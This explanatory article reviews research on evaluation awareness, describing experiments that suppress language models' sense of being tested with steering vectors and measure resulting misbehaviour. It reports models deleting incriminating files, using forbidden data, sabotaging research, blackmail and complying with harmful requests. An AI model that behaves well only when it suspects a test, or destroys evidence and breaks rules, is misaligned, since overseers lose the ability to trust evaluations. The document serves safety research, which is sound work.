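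Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an experiment of this kind from 2025. Researchers put the model in 100 staged situations where it could take a harmful action, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Without an edit, the model mentioned that it might be in a test over 80 percent of the time, and it never took the harmful action. The researchers then subtracted vectors related to evaluation awareness. Some came from sparse autoencoders and had labels such as "fake or suspicious content". Others were differences between two prompts, such as one stating that the assistant is being tested and another stating that it is having a conversation.

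Every vector made the model mention tests less often. Most left the rate of harmful actions at zero or raised it to between 1 and 5 percent, and the highest rate was 8 to 9 percent. Subtracting ten random autoencoder features of the same size as the chosen ones led to no harmful actions, so disturbance alone does not explain the effect. This control is weaker for the vectors made from pairs of prompts, because the researchers did not match their sizes.

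The effect also depended on the situation. In 50 tests of whether the model would sabotage research, harmful actions rose from zero to a few percent. In a test involving financial crimes, they stayed at zero, but the unedited model had mentioned being tested only 10 percent of the time. In at least some situations, then, good behaviour depended partly on something the vectors suppressed. An earlier Claude model, Sonnet 4, took harmful actions in about 11 percent of the first set of situations without any edit.

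It is harder to establish that the vectors suppressed only the model's belief that it was being tested. In one example, the edited model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual for an unedited model that misbehaves. Anthropic suggests that the edit may have degraded the model's reasoning, or made it take every available action without considering the ethics. In another example, the model used data marked "do not use" and acknowledged that this broke the rules. This could mean that it thought the situation was real, or that the edit had weakened its regard for rules. A vector might also combine evaluation awareness with something related to ethics, though Anthropic considers this less likely because neither the prompts nor the features seem to refer to good or bad behaviour.

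Anthropic also checked whether the features matter when nobody edits them, using 1,000 responses from an earlier stage of the model's training. Among responses that did not mention a test, activity in the features predicted whether the model would behave well, but only slightly better than chance. The features may therefore contribute to the model's ordinary behaviour, but they explain little of its variation.

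In February 2026, Anthropic published similar experiments in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. This time the random controls came from pairs of ordinary sentences, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. One of the four vectors, which contrasted testing with conversation, clearly increased misbehaviour in long simulated conversations. Most of the increase came from the model helping users with harmful requests and obeying harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. Rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime stayed close to zero.

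The researchers also checked for some side effects. The model's scores on two sets of practical biology questions did not change significantly, and neither did its tendency to flatter users. The edit had therefore not caused general damage, although these checks might miss a change in how carefully the model reasons about ethics.

The edit was incomplete, so the low rate of blackmail does not show what Opus 4.6 would do if it believed the situation was real. When another model translated Opus 4.6's activations into words, the translations still often mentioned a test, even when the written response did not. Like the CoinRun agent that still avoided some buzzsaws, Opus 4.6 seems to have kept part of what the edit was supposed to remove.

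There is another explanation for the extra help with harmful requests. Anthropic notes that asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, suppressing that question would also make the model worse at spotting harmful requests from real users, and its good behaviour would not have depended on thinking it was being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's later system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar pattern of more cooperation with misuse but limited effects on deception and power-seeking.

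Other studies give further reasons to be careful with the label. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered GPT-OSS-20B with features related to scheming and with features related to sycophancy, the tendency to please people. Both sets increased evaluation awareness by similar amounts. Testing only the scheming features might have seemed to show a special link between scheming and recognising tests.

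Evaluation awareness may not be a single belief either. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) steered the language model Qwen3-32B and distinguished responses in which the model thought the user was testing its abilities from those in which it thought the user was testing whether it would refuse. These beliefs could favour opposite actions, since a model that expects a test of its abilities has a reason to comply. In rare cases, steering towards evaluation awareness also produced spurious claims about a test.

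*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) makes the belief easier to observe by training a model to output a special marker when it believes it is being tested. Telling the model in the prompt that it was not being evaluated almost eliminated the marker, and editing activations with vectors worked less well. Telling the model that it was in deployment also had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can test a model that is already in use. A vector that represents deployment might therefore not remove the model's belief that it is being tested.
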